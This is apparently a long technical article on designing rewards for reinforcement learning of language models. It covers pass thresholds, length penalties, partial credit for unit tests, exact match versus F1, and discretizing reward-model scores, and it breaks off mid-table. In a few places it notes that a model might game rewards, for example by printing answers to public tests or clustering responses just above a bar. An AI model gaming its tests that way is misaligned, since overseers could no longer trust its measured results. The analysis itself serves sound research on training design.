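The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample with the hard tolerance and 0.64 times with the distance-based reward. This is because a model that has not yet learned to draw would almost never earn anything under the hard tolerance. On the 512-pixel chart, a mark placed at random has about a 1 in 800 chance of landing within 10 pixels of the target, but about a 39% chance of landing within 181 pixels if the target is in the center.

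Dong and colleagues made the reward graded and the tolerance 18 times wider at the same time, so their comparison doesn't quite show that continuous rewards are essential for learning to draw, as they conclude. A pass/fail reward with a wide tolerance might also have let the model start learning. Final answers improved modestly, with accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a test of questions about charts, rising from 37.9% with the hard tolerance to 39.1% with the graded reward.

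Their zoom tool comes closer to isolating the width. The model crops an image to the region it wants to inspect, and the reward compares the crop with the correct region using the F1 overlap score. A weight on surplus area determines how much a generous crop loses. The paper gives a threshold of 0.5, and its illustration shows rewards of exactly 0 and 1, so the reward seems to have been pass/fail in practice. Suppose a crop contains the whole target and has k times its area. With a weight w on the surplus, the score is

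2 / (2 + w(k − 1))

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the crop can be up to 3 times as large as the target and still pass when w = 1, and up to 21 times as large when w = 0.1. Lowering w to 0.1 raised accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of finding details in images, from 42.9% to 46.3%, and the average number of tool calls from 2.1 to 3.2. A wide tolerance suits this task because a loose crop still contains what the model needs to see.

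### When a strict bar is worth the lost passes

A designer may also raise the threshold because the checker is too lenient. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy partly on simulated attempts and used a vision-language model to judge which ones succeeded. The paper compared the judge's plain yes-or-no answers with human labels on 40 attempts. The judge passed 15 of the 22 real successes but also 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of its passes were wrong.

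The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the judge assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8. Accepting a plain yes corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.5. They report that the higher threshold greatly reduced false positives. However, raising the threshold cannot recover real successes the judge missed and may cause it to miss more, and it had already missed 7 of 22 when giving plain answers.

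The trade made sense for this robot because its policy learned by imitating the attempts that passed, so every false positive was a failure for it to copy. A false negative only wasted one of the 500 simulated attempts that Guo and colleagues generated per task in each round. False negatives would do more harm under GRPO, because a success that fails the check gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. The researchers compared the two rules only on labels, so their results don't show how much the stricter threshold improved the robot.

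### Cutoffs on length

A cap on response length also acts as a threshold. A response that reaches the cap before giving its answer fails, however sound its reasoning. Some designers also include length in the reward to save compute, and a badly chosen length cutoff can then make training suppress correct answers.

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes such a case from training Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model built by a single researcher. The reward for a reasoning version of the model scored responses in groups of 16. A correct response earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong response earned 0.

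At first sight this is harmless, since every correct response earns more than every wrong one. But advantages depend on the group's mean. If a fraction p of the group is correct and half of the correct responses count as short, the mean reward is

p × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = ¾p

A long correct response therefore has an advantage proportional to ½ − ¾p, which is negative when p is greater than 2/3. In a group of 16, that happens from 11 correct responses upward. The following table shows each reward minus the group mean. (Dividing by the spread changes the sizes but not the signs.)

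| Correct out of 16 | Mean reward | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 12 | 0.56 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

Once the model is good at a prompt, training pushes down its longer correct solutions. A smaller deduction delays this but doesn't prevent it. If long correct responses earn 0.9 instead of 0.5, the critical pass rate rises to 95%, so in a group of 16, training pushes them down only when every response is correct.

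The training run followed the pattern Vollmer's proof suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps and then fell to 34.3% by step 78. On a 2026 competition from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it rose from 12.1% to 42.4% by step 50 and then fell to 24.2%. By step 78, the average pass rate in training was above 56.7%, and some groups had pass rates above two thirds.

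Vollmer blames the sign flip rather than short reasoning itself, because the model had done well at step 40 with a median of only 1,122 tokens on the science questions. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since the median had fallen to 676 tokens by step 78, which may be too few. The evidence also comes from a single run, and the drop on the mathematics competition was six problems out of 33.

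Vollmer's fix is to set the advantage of any correct response to zero when it would otherwise be negative. Some pressure toward brevity remains, because making short correct responses more likely makes all other responses less likely. Three later specialist versions of the model were trained with the fix, but Vollmer never repeated the reasoning run with it, so it is not known whether the fix would have prevented the decline.

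Another option is to replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual penalty, so that one extra token never changes the reward much. DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deducts nothing from the reward for responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The deduction then grows linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, the maximum length, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

Vollmer's problem can still occur with a slope. If the other 15 responses in a group are correct and short, a correct response of 18,432 tokens still falls below the mean reward. But a slope limits the problem to very long responses, whereas a cut at the median counts about half of the correct responses as long, even when all of them are short.

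### Moving the bar during training

A reward threshold that suits a weak policy becomes too easy to meet as the policy improves. ReST, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, addressed this by sampling a batch of responses and fine-tuning the model on it several times, raising the threshold each time so that later rounds used fewer, better responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes growing the dataset and improving the policy as separate offline stages in ReST. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST for mathematics and code by using a binary reward. With only two reward values, the threshold cannot be raised, so progress has to come from sampling new responses and fine-tuning again.

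A threshold can also move automatically. If the designer sets it at the 80th percentile of the policy's current scores, about 20% of responses pass at every stage of training. But the pass rate then no longer shows progress, because it stays at about 20% whether the policy improves or gets worse. Vollmer's cutoff at the median length was a moving threshold, recalculated for every group.

Zou and colleagues tried an automatic threshold for a different purpose, to decide when to cut an episode short. Every six training steps, they reset it to a fixed quantile of the turn-to-turn change in the model's estimates. With the 60% quantile, the success rate reached 60.3%, compared with 42.0% for plain PPO and 49.0% for their standard rule. With the 40% and 80% quantiles, it was about 44%. When they computed the threshold once, before training, the 60% quantile did worst of the three they tried. This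 inconsistency suggests that the 60.3% result was partly luck.

Vollmer's earlier training stage shows how an automatic rule can go wrong. The rule lowered the cap on response length by 4,096 tokens whenever two batches in a row had almost no correct responses cut off, an apparent sign that the cap was doing little harm. The cap fell from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens. Three quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need a few hundred tokens, and none were science questions. By step 198, accuracy on GPQA Diamond had dropped from 52.0% to 43.4%, and the median response there was about a fifth of its former length. Vollmer attributes the drop to rewarding brevity on the easy tasks. The share of responses cut off did not reveal the problem, because a model that writes less also hits the cap less often.

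### A procedure for choosing the bar

1. **Plot the scores.** Score a few hundred responses from the current policy and draw a histogram, separately for each type of task. A bar in a gap between two clusters separates few responses that are nearly alike. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) shows that this check can be useful before any training. A vision-language model scored clips of an agent playing a simple grid game, and the scores clustered near 0.40 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 agreed best with the true outcomes. When the agent used the thresholded scores to decide which experience to learn from, 0.5 worked well and 0.40 did worse. The raw scores also worked, but the agent needed about 537,000 steps to reach 80% success, against 357,000 with the threshold at 0.5. (The agent was a DQN, not a language model, and each figure is an average of three runs.)

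2. **Choose a bar that the policy sometimes reaches.** According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, a binary reward is fine for a true pass/fail task if the model already succeeds some of the time. The bell curve gives a rough idea of how often that is. With a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, a bar of 0.7 gives a group of 16 responses a 31% chance of containing any pass at all. A bar of 0.6 raises the chance to 94%. Groups without a pass teach GRPO nothing.

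3. **Keep the test fixed.** Choose the evaluation before comparing bars, and score every run on it. During training, record the mean score, the spread and the pass rates at several other thresholds as well as the pass rate at the bar. If the pass rate rises while the mean stays flat, the policy may be gambling, or gathering its responses just above the bar.

4. **Raise the bar in small steps.** In the running example, moving the bar from 0.5 to 0.8 turns three passes into failures at once. Moving it to 0.58 affects only the response at 0.55. After each change, plot the scores again and check that the policy still passes sometimes on every type of task.

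## Choosing between all-or-nothing and partial credit

A threshold converts a single score into a pass or a fail. Many tasks instead have separate checks, such as 20 unit tests for a program, and the designer has to decide whether to reward a response that passes only some of them.

Requiring every part to be correct makes success much rarer than success on any single part. A program that passes each of 20 independent tests with probability 0.9 passes them all with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Under the pass-rate reward, the same program earns 0.9 on average.

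| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 20 | Chance that a group of 16 contains a full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 99.9% |

Real tests aren't independent, since a program with the right method tends to pass nearly all of them. Partial credit adds information only when a program passes some tests and fails others. If the 20 tests always passed or failed together, the program would pass them all 90% of the time and the two rewards would be identical.

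The two rewards also differ in how much credit they give for fixing a failing test. With 20 tests, each fix raises the pass rate by 0.05, including the last one. The all-tests reward stays at zero through the first 19 fixes, and the last fix earns the full reward.

GRPO's rescaling can increase this difference. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes all 20 tests, fourteen pass 19, and one crashes and passes none.

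| Program | Advantage, all-tests reward | Advantage, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 20 | +3.87 | +0.46 |
| Passes 19 (each of fourteen) | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Passes 0 | −0.26 | −3.87 |

When the reward is the pass rate, the one crash largely determines how the whole group's rewards are scaled. The correct program is reinforced about twice as strongly as a single near miss, but the fourteen near misses together get about seven times as much reinforcement as the correct program. This is fine if a near miss is a sound program with a small bug, but harmful if it is a wrong method that happens to pass most of the tests.

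### A controlled comparison on code

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards, holding everything else fixed. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and used no KL penalty. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, a related method. The table shows averages over 403 held-out problems, counting only full passes.

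| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-tests | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-tests | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

All-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards led to nearly the same pass@1 scores, except for Qwen3-4B, which scored 2.2 points lower with partial credit. On pass@16, scores were 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with partial credit in every case.

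The pass@16 gap is consistent but small. For the first row, Li and colleagues list 15 problems that only the all-tests model solved and 8 that only the pass-rate model solved. 23 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The table also gives no spread across repeated runs, and all four rows use the same test problems, so they aren't independent confirmations. The results are good evidence that partial credit didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

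Partial credit also did not expand the set of problems the model could solve. On the training set, the two versions of the first model had the same result on 97% of the problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. Of the rest, 52 were solved only by the all-tests version and 45 only by the pass-rate version.

Partial credit sped up early training under GRPO, but the lead faded as training went on. Under RLOO, it helped little even early on. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO, unlike RLOO, divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in pass rate when full passes are scarce.

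Giving harder tests more weight, an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model, worked no better than using the plain pass rate as the reward. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The weighting only approximated MiMo's, because Xiaomi had not published the details.

### Near misses that point the wrong way

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate is almost binary in practice because programs tend to pass every test or none. Among groups whose programs did not all get the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1. Since the reward was dense, they looked at the direction in which it pushed the model.

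To test this, they used 392 problems for which an early version of the policy had produced no fully correct program, so the all-tests reward would have given it no training signal. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote a correct solution to each problem. They then applied one small GRPO update to the policy, using the pass rates of its own failed programs as rewards, and measured whether the correct solution had become more likely.

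The update hardly made the correct solution more likely, with changes clustered close to zero. When the researchers added a reworded copy of that solution to the group, the update made the original clearly more likely under either reward.

The second half of that result is less informative than it looks, because rewarding near-copies of a text naturally makes that text more likely. The first half is also limited, because a policy can move toward a correct program without moving toward the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Still, if higher pass rates reliably meant progress, some of that progress should have appeared as a shift toward correct code, and on average almost none did.

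Li and colleagues found the reason by applying the update from one program at a time. Within a single group, updates from some programs raised the probability of the correct solution and updates from others lowered it, so they largely canceled out.

One example asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the *other* cells, modulo 12345. One program in the group multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divided it by each cell in turn. This method gives correct answers but is too slow on large grids, and the program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the reference solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward made the slow program more likely and the one with the fixable error less likely.

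To find out how common this is, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct solution. They labeled a failure helpful if it was close to the solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that fits the tests, or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. In 116 of the 318 groups that contained both kinds, the top harmful program scored higher than the top helpful one.

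The 57.4% figure is at the top of a wide range. The judge had seen each program's pass rate, and hiding it lowered the share to 41.9%. Stricter instructions lowered it to 21.7%, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge it ranged from 21.5% to 26.6%. One pair of programs out of 16 is enough to trigger the measure, and it doesn't measure how much of the update cancels. The other measure varied less. Under every judge and every set of instructions, the pass rate ranked a harmful program first in 29% to 37% of the mixed groups.

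DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model from 2025, had been trained without partial credit for a related reason. Its developers expected that rewarding the model for passing a fraction of the tests would teach it to print the answers to public tests or to settle for the easy cases. The slow grid program is a milder case because it doesn't exploit the tests, but it still earns a higher reward than a program that is closer to being correct.

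### Where partial credit helped on code

Other teams have had better results with partial credit. Klear-Reasoner (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that training on code worked better with a pass-rate reward than with a pass/fail one.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious design. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests therefore earns 0.095, and passing the last test adds about 1.

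They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 contest problems and compared this reward with a binary one on three versions of the tests.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary | LiveCodeBench, capped partial credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests, invalid ones filtered out | 67.84% | 68.39% | +0.55 |
| Original tests of the dataset | 65.41% | 66.30% | +0.89 |
| New tests, no filter | 66.02% | 67.21% | +1.19 |

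These gains are small, and there is no measure of how much results vary between runs. Most of the paper's headline 3-point improvement comes from the better tests, which alone raised the binary score from 65.41% to 67.84%.

Many of the new tests were wrong. The filter rejected about 30% of them, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. Under a binary reward, a single wrong test can make a correct program count as a failure, while under partial credit the program still scores higher than the broken programs it is compared with. Partial credit should therefore help most when the tests are worst, and it did help most without the filter.

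The damage from wrong tests depends on how they are spread across problems. With about 40 tests per problem and 10% of them invalid at random, only 1.5% of problems would have a fully valid set, and training on binary rewards would have been nearly hopeless. It worked well, so either the wrong tests are concentrated in a minority of problems or correct programs often pass them anyway.

The cap also matters when a group contains a correct program. In the earlier group of 16, Zhang and colleagues' reward gives the correct program an advantage of +3.80, each near miss −0.20 and the crash −0.98. These advantages are close to those from the all-tests reward, except that the crash scores lower than the near misses. But when no program in the group passes every test, the cap has little effect. GRPO's rescaling magnifies a difference of 0.01 as easily as a difference of 0.1, so the pass rates influence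 the update just as they would without a cap. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' results changed little when the size of the partial reward varied between 0.05 and 0.20.

Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, got a much larger effect from a different kind of partial credit. Their 8-billion-parameter model writes programs for OrcaFlex, a simulator that engineers use for mooring lines, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. The reward has four levels:

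| Reward | What the program achieved |
|---|---|
| 0 | Failed the checks on format, syntax or safety |
| 0.1 | Passed those checks but didn't run properly or deliver usable files |
| 0.4 | Ran and delivered, but failed an engineering check |
| 1 | Passed every engineering check |

After supervised training, the model completed 46.8% of 665 test tasks. GRPO with the four-level reward raised this to 51.4%. GRPO with a binary reward resulted in 46.5%, so reinforcement learning improved the completion rate only when the reward included the middle levels.

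In the first pass through the training tasks, 73% of the programs already earned full marks. This contradicts the obvious explanation, that the model rarely succeeded and needed partial credit to make progress. Of 438 usable groups of four programs, 142 contained different rewards under the four-level scheme, compared with 118 under a binary reward. The extra levels therefore provided a training signal in only 24 more groups, although they also ranked the failures within groups that already had some signal.

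Such a large gain from so small a change calls for some caution. Xue and colleagues trained on 150 tasks for 57 steps, and apparently ran each version once. Their reported margins of error, about one point, come from evaluating the same finished model three times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Nearly all of the improvement was on tasks that changed only the numbers in a familiar setup, where completion rose from 80.8% to 88.8%.

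Unlike a pass rate, their levels form a sequence. A program must be free of syntax errors to run, and it must run to satisfy the engineering checks. A program that scores 0.4 has therefore completed a step that every successful program must complete, which may not be true of one that passes 84% of its unit tests.

### Partial credit first, then all-or-nothing

If partial credit helps early and misleads later, a designer could start with it and then drop it. Li and colleagues tried this with their first model, using the pass rate as the reward for 256 steps and the all-tests reward for the remaining 512. The model scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% with the all-tests reward throughout. Switching recovered what the pass rate had lost on pass@16, but starting with partial credit gave no lasting advantage.

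Starting with partial credit can change the final result only if the model would not have begun learning from the all-tests reward alone. *DELTA* (2025) studied such a case. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers trained a model on synthetic programming tasks, first rewarding pass rates and then using binary rewards, to help it find algorithms it had been missing. Li and colleagues' own models could already solve many of their training problems, so they faced no comparable barrier.

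This suggests switching from partial credit to the all-tests reward once most groups contain a full pass. A group of 16 has an even chance of containing one when the policy fully passes 4.2% of the time, which corresponds to passing each of 20 independent tests about 85% of the time. Well below this level, the all-tests reward provides no training signal for most groups. Once most groups contain a full pass, the policy can learn from those, and partial credit for near misses matters less. Neither study tested a switch based on this kind of measurement. Li and colleagues switched after a fixed number of steps, so their experiment doesn't show whether better timing would have changed the outcome.

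### Exact match and word overlap

Answers to factual questions raise the same choice. An *exact match* reward gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference, after removing differences such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. The graded alternative is F1, here computed on words. If precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

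F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Luther Gulick" and the answer is "Gulick", precision is 1, recall is ½, and F1 is 0.67. If the reference is "12 March 1912" and the answer is "12 March 1921", precision and recall are both ⅔, so F1 is again 0.67. F1 gives the same score to the first answer, which is right, and the second, which is wrong. Exact match gives both 0. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these as typical faults of the two rewards: exact match gives no credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and F1 rewards wrong answers that are worded similarly.

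Most experiments on this choice concern search agents, models that look things up before they answer. Search-R1, a widely copied training method from 2025, rewards only exact matches, while many later systems give partial credit using F1. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, training with PPO in the Search-R1 setup and testing on seven sets of questions.

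| Training reward | 7B model, exact match | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 |

Training on F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when the models were tested on F1. The training curves show that the F1-trained model did worse because it stopped giving answers at some points, which made its score drop sharply. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before.

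Xu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. With these penalties, the collapse disappeared, and F1 overtook exact match at both model sizes.

Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the model gains nothing by trying to answer. But the same is true of exact match, which gives zero to even more answers. If anything, F1 should discourage silence more, because a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference earns some credit. The explanation therefore doesn't account for why F1 collapsed and exact match didn't. The researchers also show no run that combines exact match with the penalties, so we can't tell how much of the final lead comes from partial credit and how much from requiring the model to answer.

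In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used GRPO with groups of five and repeated each run with three random seeds. Besides exact match and F1, they tried a version of F1 with a floor, which gives a reward of 0.1 to an answer that follows the required format but shares no words with the reference.

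| Training reward | Exact match on test questions | Multi-step questions left unfinished | Highest training reward (one seed) | Highest exact-match rate in training (same seed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 22.8% | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 12.7% | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with format floor | 0.307 | 5.0% | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The first column gives the average of the best scores within 180 steps; the score before training was 0.092. Exact match came last with all three seeds. If the choice of reward made no difference, there would be a 1/27 chance that a reward named in advance came last all three times, and a 1/9 chance that some reward did, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. One of the exact-match runs also continued to step 310 and climbed from 0.249 to 0.318, which suggests that the reward may just be slow to take effect.

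Plain F1 didn't collapse here, even though it had no penalty for failing to answer. The model trained on exact match failed to finish most often. Among rollouts that answered after two searches, the most successful number of searches, the exact-match model was slightly the best of the three. In both studies, the losing reward made the model fail to answer more often, not answer less accurately. Comparing only average scores would hide this, and a designer might replace the answer check when the fault was in how training treated unfinished attempts.

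The last two columns show that training reward can't be used to tell which of two rewards works better, since each reward has its own scale. The format floor produced the highest training reward and the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because it gives credit for wrong answers in the right format. At the start of training, all three versions gave exact matches about 4.5% to 4.8% of the time, while their rewards already ranged from 0.045 to 0.113. Wan and colleagues tested a similar bonus for correctly formatted wrong answers on a 7-billion-parameter model, and it had almost no effect on the results.

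Two rewards can produce nearly the same average score but help with different kinds of questions. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that can use a search engine and a Python interpreter. Its average exact-match score over five sets of questions was 48.0% when trained with exact match as the reward and 48.2% when trained with F1. But F1 raised the score from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, both of which ask for facts. Judging from the averages, the other three sets lost about 2 points between them, with the losses on GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables.

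This is what we would expect from the date example, since a number that is only partly correct is wrong, while a partial name often still identifies the right person. A designer with mixed data could use F1 for names and exact match for numbers, although Kumar and colleagues didn't try this.

Another option is to make the pass/fail verdict more accurate instead of giving partial credit. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a cheap language model that judges whether the answer means the same as the reference, and their agent improved substantially. In 97.6% of cases, the cheap model's verdict matched that of the more expensive model used to grade the final tests. Both models come from Google's Gemini family and may share some mistakes, but a manual inspection of 100 of the final grades found few problems. When answers are short and a reference exists, this method solves the problem F1 was meant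 to solve, without rewarding wrong dates.

### What explains the disagreement

If partial credit helps because success is rare, weaker models should benefit more. The 0.8-billion-parameter search agent fits this prediction. With exact matches at about 4.6%, at least 79% of its groups of five would have contained none at the start. Two other models don't fit. Xue and colleagues' model gained the most while already succeeding 73% of the time, and Li and colleagues' weakest model finished below 23% on pass@1 and got no benefit from partial credit. The rarity of success seems to explain faster early learning better than it explains higher final performance.

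Checking errors explain some of the results on code. Zhang and colleagues' gains were largest with the least reliable tests, whereas Li and colleagues used established test suites, including LeetCode tests that had been run against known solutions. But partial credit can help even without checking errors. When Xue and colleagues had people inspect 100 programs, their checker had reached the right verdict on every one.

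The explanation that fits the most cases is that partial credit helps when it closely tracks the goal. It fits the four-level reward, whose steps every successful program must take. It also fits F1, which helped with names and hurt with numbers, and the pass rate, which often favors a method that can never pass everything. The main exception is the result from Zhang and colleagues, who used ordinary pass rates and still gained a little. They also made a full pass worth more than ten times as much as any near miss, which Li and colleagues never tried. Training one model on capped and uncapped pass rates, with clean and faulty tests, would distinguish between these explanations.

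### A check before choosing

A designer can find out which case applies from a few hours of sampling. The designer draws 16 responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred training prompts and saves the result of each check as well as the total.

A designer can first check the share of groups that contain both a full pass and a failure. If it is more than about half, the all-or-nothing reward already provides plenty of training signal, and Li and colleagues' results give little reason to add partial credit for ordinary unit tests. If it is close to zero, the designer needs partial credit or easier prompts, at least for a while.

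The next step is to test whether a higher partial score means that a response is closer to success. Each group without a full pass supplies two failed responses with clearly different scores. A model gets several attempts to repair each one, using only small edits so that it can't start over. The result is how often the higher-scoring response is easier to fix, which would be half the time if the score were useless. With 100 pairs that differ in how easy they are to fix, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so anything under about 60% is hard to tell from chance. The slow grid program would lose this comparison despite its 84%, because no small edit makes its division of enormous integers fast enough.

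For question answering, a person can do the same job faster. They can take 100 answers that are not exact matches, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the average F1 of the two sets, doing this separately for names, dates and quantities. Where wrong answers score about as high as right ones, training on F1 will mostly teach the model to write answers that look like the reference answer.

Some checks fail nearly every response, including responses that look correct. Running a known good solution against these checks helps show whether the problem is in the check or the policy. Where possible, fixing a faulty check is better than softening the reward to compensate. If there are too many to fix, a small capped credit like Zhang and colleagues' is a reasonable hedge.

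If partial scores pass the test, a full pass should still be worth far more than the best near miss. The comparison should be with an all-or-nothing run from the same starting model, with both scored on full success only. It should include pass@16 as well as pass@1, because the drawback that Li and colleagues found was barely visible with one attempt per problem.

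## Converting a reward model's or judge's score to pass or fail

A reward model returns a decimal number, so two responses almost never tie. Training then favors the higher-scoring one, even if people would see no difference in quality. Converting the scores to pass or fail removes many of these meaningless differences, but it also removes some real ones.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call the problem oversensitivity. They illustrate it with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and eight possible answers, six of them correct. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

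These differences matter because the model can learn them. Suppose a group has three correct answers: Djokovic at −1.3, Barbora Strýcová at −1.7 and Hsieh Su-wei at −8.2. GRPO gives them advantages of +0.77, +0.64 and −1.41, so training makes Hsieh, a correct answer, less likely. More data doesn't average this out if the reward model gives Hsieh a low score every time. With pass/fail rewards, all three would pass and the group would cause no update.

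### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the possible responses to a prompt fall into a few levels of true quality, u, and that responses on the same level are equally good. They then measure a reward r in two ways. *Discriminative ability* is how often the better of two responses gets the higher score:

D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

*Specificity* is how often two equally good responses get the same score:

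Spec(ε) = 1 − P(|r(a) − r(b)| > ε, given u(a) = u(b))

The tolerance ε is the largest score difference that still counts as a tie. Most reward model benchmarks measure only discriminative ability, because they assume that one response is always better than the others.

Skywork V1's scores on the Wimbledon prompt show how much depends on where the cut falls.

| Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
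|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, tolerance of 3 | 83% | 25% |
| Pass if above −17 | 83% | 69% |
| Pass if above the median | 67% | 50% |

A cutoff of −17 passes every correct answer except Farah. Any cutoff low enough to pass Farah would also pass Sock, which is incorrect. A cutoff at the median always fails half of the answers, and here that includes two correct ones. But choosing −17 required knowing which answers were correct.

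### When a cut improves the score

The theoretical argument for a cutoff assumes that a score equals the response's quality level times a step size s, plus a constant and an error. If the error is always smaller than s/2 in magnitude, scores from different levels never overlap. The raw score then ranks every better response above every worse one, but equally good responses almost never get the same score.

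With two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them makes both measures perfect. Viswanathan and colleagues show that when errors are uniformly distributed, the raw score can't average more than 5/6 on the two measures, whatever the tolerance. A badly placed threshold loses this advantage. If it falls in the middle of the good responses' scores, then half the time one of two equally good responses passes and the other fails.

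This is the exception that Cohen acknowledged, in which quality comes in steps and a cut can raise a score's correlation with it.

Whether converting a score to pass or fail makes it track quality more closely depends on the size of the score's error. Suppose half of the responses are good, half are bad, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the average scores of good and bad responses are four standard deviations of the error apart, a cutoff halfway between them raises the correlation with quality from 0.89 to 0.95. If they are only two apart, the cutoff lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.68. At about 2.4 standard deviations, the cutoff leaves the correlation unchanged.

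Viswanathan and colleagues view the cut more favorably, finding that it improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity at every level of noise. But that average gives a lot of credit for ties. A reward that gave every response the same score would get 50%, although a model could learn nothing from it, and the cut raises the average even for a reward model that is almost pure noise. The average is useful for finding oversensitivity, but a higher average doesn't guarantee better training.

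### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the quality levels lie, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the scores with a method called reward clustering, which needs no retraining of the reward model:

1. **Score each response several times.** Each of four passes through the reward model switches off a random 2% of its units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of the four scores is an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
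2. **Compare every pair.** Treating each score as a bell curve with that spread, compute the probability that the two scores differ by less than a tolerance Δ.
3. **Group the responses.** Merge the closest responses first, and continue as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a minimum p*.
4. **Replace scores with ranks.** Order the clusters by their mean score and give every response in a cluster the same whole number.

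The result can have more than two levels. For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 points and p* was 0.8. If each score has a spread of 2, two responses with scores up to about 7.6 points apart can share a cluster.

But clustering can't correct a wrong ranking. On the Wimbledon prompt, this rule clusters both men's doubles winners with the two wrong answers unless the repeated scores vary by more than about 3 points.

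The tolerance seems to matter more than the estimate of uncertainty, since changing the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference. A simpler rule that merges scores within a fixed distance might therefore work about as well. The full method slowed training from 64 to 56 prompts per minute. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the tolerance using only 13 handwritten prompts.

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has a part whose prompts have several correct answers. Four reward models were tested on that part. The table gives discriminative ability, then specificity.

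| Reward model | Raw score | Median cut | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
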